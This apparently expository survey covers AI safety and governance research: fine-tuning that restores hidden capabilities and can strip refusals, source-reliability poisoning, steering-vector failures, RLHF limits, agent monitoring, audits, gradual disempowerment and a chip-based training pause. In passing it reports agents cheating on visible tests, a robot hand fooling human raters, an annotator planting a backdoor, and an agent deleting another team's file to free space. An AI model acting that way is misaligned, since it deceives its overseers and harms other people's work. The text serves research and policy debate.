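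Nobody knows exactly what a large language model can do, so the team mostly used small models with known abilities. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often the letters a, b or c appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. The model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old capability and g is a small addition that the researchers called a wrapper.

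The researchers looked for wrappers by pruning, or deleting parts of the network. When b had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used a small learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a and lowered its performance on the new task. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). In most cases, a probe could recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model. The exception was a model that had little training on counting b before fine-tuning and was fine-tuned with a larger learning rate, so more aggressive fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper.

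The team found further evidence through reverse fine-tuning, in which they trained the models on the original task again. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered the original skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted b took about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate to learn to count a.

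Kirk ran a more realistic version with models that write simple children's stories. He fine-tuned them not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some still wrote many twists when this retraining began, so their quick recovery proves little. The fairest comparison uses two models that began retraining with twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 steps, the two models put twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control.

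Jain and colleagues concluded that if safety training works in the same way, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon still has the knowledge, and a customer who fine-tunes the chatbot for another purpose might accidentally remove the refusal. This conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which revived old capabilities by training on tasks that used them and did not include a safety-trained chatbot. They did cite other studies that had used similar methods in more realistic settings.

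Later work has mostly assumed that fine-tuning reduces safety and studied how to limit the loss. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derived theoretical limits on how far two protective methods can preserve safety while improving performance on a new task. The limits depend partly on how similar the data are. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) criticises the common practice of adding an average safety loss to the training objective, because a good average can hide cases in which safety gets worse. Its method limits how often this happens, and did so better than standard methods in tests. Both papers are about preserving safe behaviour, whereas Jain and colleagues called for methods that delete unsafe capabilities.

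### Learning which sources to rely on

Fine-tuning can also change how a model learns from later data. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that proved accurate earlier in training. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov led the project, and he and Krueger turned what the paper calls Krueger's "vague notion" into an experiment. The paper appeared at ICML in 2024.

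The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. They wrote definitions saying who each alias was, each beginning with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The first stage of fine-tuning used these definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. One tag was reliable, meaning its definitions always matched the answers, while the other tag's definitions never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. The second stage used true definitions of new aliases under both tags, without any questions.

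Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. It had fitted both kinds of definition equally well in training, and nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating them differently. The researchers called this implicit meta-learning because the model had learned how to learn without an algorithm designed to teach it that. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. The team also found it in other families of language models and in an image classifier.

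When the tags were right 95% of the time instead of always, the model took in false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. An attacker could exploit this by building a source's record of accuracy before using it to spread falsehoods, and widely repeated myths might have the same effect without an attacker.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result. At least for that type of question, the effect therefore cannot come simply from giving more weight to a source with a good record than to an unknown one.

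The team offered a partial explanation for the main effect. Training on a definition and training on a question about the same alias each move the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, these two directions were more similar for the reliable tag, so learning a definition also improved the answers. Ordinary training in small batches may make these directions more similar. Larger batches weakened the effect, but they also made the model worse overall. The team also considered whether the model looks up an alias's tag when it answers, but this seems unlikely because linear probes could not recover the tag from the model's activations in the standard set-up.

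All of these experiments used artificial data. The closest later result that Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss comes from a 2024 study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that their model answered questions about those documents better. But usefulness in that study depended on how often documents covered a subject, rather than on whether they were true.

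### Traces of when a model learned something

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Rich Turner and Krueger (2025) used similar aliases to test whether a model's activations also show when it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov and Turner were at Cambridge, and Krueger was by then at Mila. They fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on six sets of aliases, one after another, and averaged its activations on test questions about each set. In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

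A linear probe could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not seen. It was less accurate for neighbouring sets. To check whether the probe was only detecting differences in activation size or the model's confidence, the researchers matched the sets on these measures, and most of the signal remained. They also fine-tuned a model to report which of two stages an alias came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on new aliases.

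It is less clear what the line measures. When the team trained on an old set again, that set's average moved to the most recent end, which suggests that the line tracks the latest exposure. But after 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, when every set was equally recent, the probe still distinguished the first from the last about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training longer on a set also moved it towards the recent end.

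A model that could tell which facts it learned recently might resist attempts to change what it treats as true, such as fine-tuning on invented documents, by identifying the planted facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raised this as a question for later research. They showed that a model can be trained to report the order in which it learned facts, but not that any model uses this information unprompted. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters. They knew the order only of what the models learned in fine-tuning, so it remains open whether one could date what a model learned in pretraining.

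### When steering fails

Another way to control a model is to change its activations directly while it runs. To steer a model towards honesty, say, one collects questions with an honest and a dishonest answer, records the model's activations for each, and averages the differences:

s = average of [a(question, honest answer) − a(question, dishonest answer)]

Here a is the list of activations at one layer of the network, and s is the steering vector. Adding s to a as the model answers new questions should make honest answers more likely. The method takes little compute because the model needs no further training.

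*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that the results of steering vary greatly from one input to another, and that some vectors stop working after reasonable changes to the prompt. How well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the dataset rather than the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) investigated the causes of this unreliability. Joschka Braun, the former intern from Tübingen, worked on it with two colleagues there, as well as Krasheninnikov in Cambridge and Krueger in Montréal.

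They tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. They built the steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. All seven types shifted the model towards the desired answer on average, and none was clearly best. But on about a third of the questions, steering made the desired answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, which makes steering hard to rely on as a safety measure. The figures include small shifts that didn't change the model's final answer, so they overstate how often steering would visibly backfire.

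The geometry of the activations helps explain the failures. For behaviours where steering worked well, the difference between the two answers' activations pointed in much the same direction on every question, so the average represented them all. Where steering worked badly, the differences pointed in many directions, some almost at right angles to the average, and the two answers' activations overlapped more along the steering direction. A developer can check both properties on the training examples before using a vector.

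Better prompts seem unlikely to fix this. When the team built vectors from the same examples with different prompts, the vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that compares seven prompt types on 36 such datasets, reports the same pattern. Braun and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to other methods that add a fixed vector, but were unsure about more flexible methods, whose changes to the activations depend on the activations themselves.

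## Reviews of the field and papers on governance

Each of these experiments tested one method at a time. KASL's members also helped to write reviews, which gather many such results and assess which problems better methods could solve. A review can establish that several teams have found the same failure, but its predictions about future systems are a matter of judgement. Members also helped to write governance papers on what companies and governments could do in the meantime. These papers base their arguments on history, how institutions work and what is technically possible. They can make a measure look workable or a danger plausible, but without trials they cannot establish how well the measure would work or how likely the danger is.

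### Which problems could better feedback solve?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), led by Stephen Casper of MIT and Xander Davies of Harvard, reviews RLHF step by step. Four of its 32 authors came from Cambridge: Anwar, Krasheninnikov, Langosco and Krueger. The review calls a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Because of the fundamental problems, developers must either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safeguards.

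The review lists as a tractable problem that annotators may not see everything that matters. In an earlier experiment, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. A second camera angle might have revealed this. A single annotator can also deliberately plant a backdoor by preferring bad answers whenever a certain phrase appears. The review considers this problem tractable too, though it was unclear how feasible such attacks were.

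More time and information do not always help, however. In another study the review discusses, people with unlimited time missed over half the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Casper and colleagues considered this problem fundamental and expected it to get worse once models exceed human ability. They said the same of the gap between what is good and what people approve of, because a model that sounds confident when it is wrong may earn a higher score. The review also lists two of KASL's own subjects, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, as fundamental problems.

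"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems as soft. It lists the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, but any method with a limited budget faces some version of that trade-off. A problem that the paper calls fundamental to RLHF may therefore affect the alternatives too.

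Developers have since replaced human judges for some tasks. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly with rewards from programs that checked mathematical answers and ran code. Such programs avoid the problem of tired or fooled annotators, but they are still proxies, and the agents in Vaid's experiments readily cheated on visible tests. KASL's ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization, one of the tractable problems, though only in small models.

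### Eighteen challenges

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is a broader review with 42 authors, six of them at Cambridge. Anwar led it, and Krueger was the senior author. It describes 18 challenges, of which seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, six concern how developers build and release them, and five concern society, including whose values to encode and who should govern the technology. It also lists more than 200 research questions, most of them about the size of a doctoral thesis. The team favoured problems that were unambiguous and ready for research, so the list is a better guide to what a new student could work on than to which dangers are greatest.

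The review defines alignment and safety separately, though people often merge them. A model is aligned if it tries to do what its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned model may still cause harm through incompetence, or because its developer wants something dangerous. The review defines assurance as any kind of evidence that a model is aligned or safe.

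One of the challenges is that fine-tuning gives little assurance of safety. Developers often look for prompts that produce harmful answers, then train the model to answer those prompts better. Because this training is based only on the answers, the model may learn to behave well on similar prompts while keeping the underlying tendency. Developers also cannot target a harmful capability they do not know about. Anwar and colleagues therefore called for methods that modify particular behaviours and asked what fine-tuning changes inside a network, a question Jain and colleagues had begun to study in Cambridge.

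Another challenge is that agents which are safe alone may not be safe together. Many agents may run on the same model, so an input that fools one could fool them all. A group might also have abilities that none of its members has, or its members might collude. Researchers had studied groups of agents in reinforcement learning for years, but it was unclear how much of that work would apply to language models.

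Direct evidence for this second problem has emerged since 2024. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, agents cheated far more often once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Another question in the review was whether making models larger improves their reasoning. Developers can now also improve reasoning by having models use more computation while answering, for example by writing out their reasoning or making many attempts. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this can bring a model with a modest training budget to frontier-level results. This makes a model's abilities harder to judge from its training alone.

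### Watching agents and opening up models

Alan Chan, then at Mila, led *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which appeared in 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. He and his co-authors avoided drawing a line between agents and other software. Instead they named four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- its designers do not specify how it should reach its goal
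- it affects the world without a person acting in between
- it behaves as if it is pursuing a goal
- it plans over long periods

The paper combines ideas about agency from several disciplines with a record of harms from earlier algorithms. It predicts harms that are delayed or spread across society, and a gradual loss of collective control. It also maintains that the people who build and deploy a system remain responsible for what it does. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file to free up space is a small example of the first two features, since it had no instruction about whose files to spare and nobody checked before it acted.

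Chan also led *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper co-authored by Krueger, about how outsiders could know where agents are operating, what they are doing and for whom. It considers three measures. Agent identifiers would show a bank, for example, that an AI agent is using its website, and could include details of the underlying model and the person responsible. Real-time monitoring would flag suspicious actions while somebody could still stop them. Activity logs would record what the agent did, so investigators could reconstruct an accident.

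A company that runs agents for its customers could do all of this itself, but people who run agents on their own or rented computers could leave the measures out. Chan and his co-authors suggested that companies supplying computing power or online tools could step in, for instance by requiring an identifier for access. This would give those companies more power and a detailed view of their customers' lives. The paper discusses these trade-offs but does not test any of the measures, so it does not show how many careless or malicious users they would catch.

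Logs and monitors record only what a system does in use. To learn what it could do, somebody has to test it. Casper and Carson Ezell led *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also from 2024, with Krueger as one of the senior authors. They compared three levels of access:

| Access | What auditors can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to their questions | Tests of visible behaviour |
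| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activity | Stronger attacks, study of the network and fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training methods, data, documents and the company's own test results | Scrutiny of how the company built the model, and better-aimed tests |

White-box auditors can still ask the model questions, so they lose nothing by having more access, but how much they gain depends on their tools. The steering experiments suggest that some methods of working with a network's activations are unreliable. Fine-tuning is a stronger reason for white-box access, because Jain and colleagues used it to bring back abilities that their models no longer displayed. A black-box auditor who saw only refusals could easily conclude that a dangerous ability was absent.

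Developers object that sharing a model's parameters could lead to their theft, and that internal documents contain trade secrets. The paper responds that auditors could work without taking anything away, either by sending their tests through an interface that runs them on the company's own computers or by working on site in a secure room, under legal duties like those of financial auditors. These safeguards reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, and an interface restricts auditors to the operations the company has designed it to support.

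Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to do so. Requiring independent audits does not settle what auditors can examine, which was the paper's subject. An independent auditor who could only question the model would still be doing a black-box audit, and one who could only read the company's documents could not test the model directly. By the paper's standard, the Illinois audits will be rigorous only if auditors can use both the model's internals and the records of its development.

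### How much proof should regulators wait for?

After Krueger moved to Montréal, he, Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT responded to a common argument against such rules, that governments should wait for better evidence of harm. Their 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* accepts that good policy needs evidence, but points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s demanded more proof to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their products, because they decide which tests to run and which results to publish. If regulators wait for proof without requiring anyone to look for it, they will tend to neglect whatever is hard to measure or expensive to reveal.

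The three therefore proposed starting with rules that produce information. Their 15 goals include registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. They compared seven jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, and found that all could do much more.

Tobacco and fossil fuels are convenient examples because the harm turned out to be real in both cases. A fair test of the historical argument would also count cases where regulators waited and the feared harm never appeared. The recommendation depends less on this history, though, because incident reports are useful whether or not the danger proves serious, and they are far less burdensome than a ban.

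Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas led *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, and Krueger was a co-author. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it, a danger that incident reports might miss.

The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they have always needed people to do the work. If AI became cheaper and better at almost all of that work, companies that kept people in important roles would lose business to companies that did not. As wages fell relative to other income, ordinary consumers would have less influence over what the economy produces. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, much as some governments funded by oil can ignore theirs. AI systems would also come to produce most of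 the culture that shapes what people believe and want.

These losses reinforce each other. People might vote to protect their incomes, but money can influence politics, and they would have less and less of it. The paper concludes that the process could become irreversible and end in catastrophe, even if every step looked reasonable to whoever took it.

The most serious objection is that the argument underestimates how much aligned AI would help. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system behave as intended. People could then ask their systems where events were heading and how to change course. They might also own the companies that AI was making rich and live on the profits. Greenblatt was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else.

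Kulveit and his co-authors answer this by pointing to competition. An owner or a country that follows cautious advice may fall behind one that ignores it, and good advice does not make rivals cooperate. Ownership is also only as secure as the government that enforces it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people with excellent advisers could still fail to coordinate. People have often failed to coordinate, but they have never all had such advisers, so the paper shows that the danger is plausible but not that it is likely.

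### Pausing training by replacing chips

If competition is the problem, an agreement that binds all the competitors might solve it. In October 2026 Krueger, who was by then running Evitable, and researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions published a study for the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility. They concluded that the world could pause frontier AI training for about a decade if factories stopped making chips that can train such models and made inference-only chips instead. Those chips can only run finished models, so people could keep using the AI they already had. This is milder than Krueger's 2025 proposal to get rid of advanced AI chips altogether.

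The plan relies on a technical difference between training and inference. Training repeatedly changes a model's parameters, and for a frontier model this takes a huge number of chips that constantly exchange data. Inference leaves the parameters unchanged and needs relatively few chips. If designers can build a chip that is good at inference but useless for large-scale training, the limit is built into the chip and does not depend on the owner's promises.

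Existing AI chips can both train and run models, which makes them harder to police than chips that can only run them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement under which inspectors would locate and monitor a large share of the world's AI chips and keep checking that owners used them only for permitted work. Replacing these chips with ones that can only run models would reduce the need to check what each owner runs, but inspectors would still have to find any training chips that owners had kept.

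The case for a pause is strongest on chip supply. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* ("How a pause in AI development might work"), Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) point to severe bottlenecks in the AI chip supply chain. Governments would therefore have relatively few producers to control. Chips already in use are a bigger problem because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges, monitoring cannot stop somebody from training models in a secret data centre.

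The plan also assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on training hardware, which is becoming less true. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, so a hidden stock of chips that was harmless in the first year might be large enough to be dangerous by the tenth. *Beyond Training* also warns that developers can raise a model's performance through inference alone, which the new chips would allow. A pause on training would therefore slow progress but not stop it. Krueger told Fortune (2026) that it was "insane" to let AI improve itself and to hand over the controls when it is not clearly aligned. A pause could still obstruct this to the extent that each improvement requires large-scale training.

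Lui (2026) criticises related proposals in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautioning against putting most technical and political effort into proving that computers are doing only inference. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue. The criticism applies here too, because a world that replaced its training chips would lose that option until it built new ones.

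Another concern is how enforcement would affect everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak described a ban on AI training as "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hardware limits partly address this objection, because chips that cannot train a model need less monitoring. The objection applies more strongly to searches for hidden chips, which would have to continue for as long as the pause did.

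Even a technically sound plan needs the support of governments. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed slowing down conceded that the two countries might not manage a verifiable limit (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The working group's study addresses whether a pause could work if the major powers agreed to one, not whether they would agree.

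Amodei favours slowing down but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would first pause AI research to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would resume it, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.
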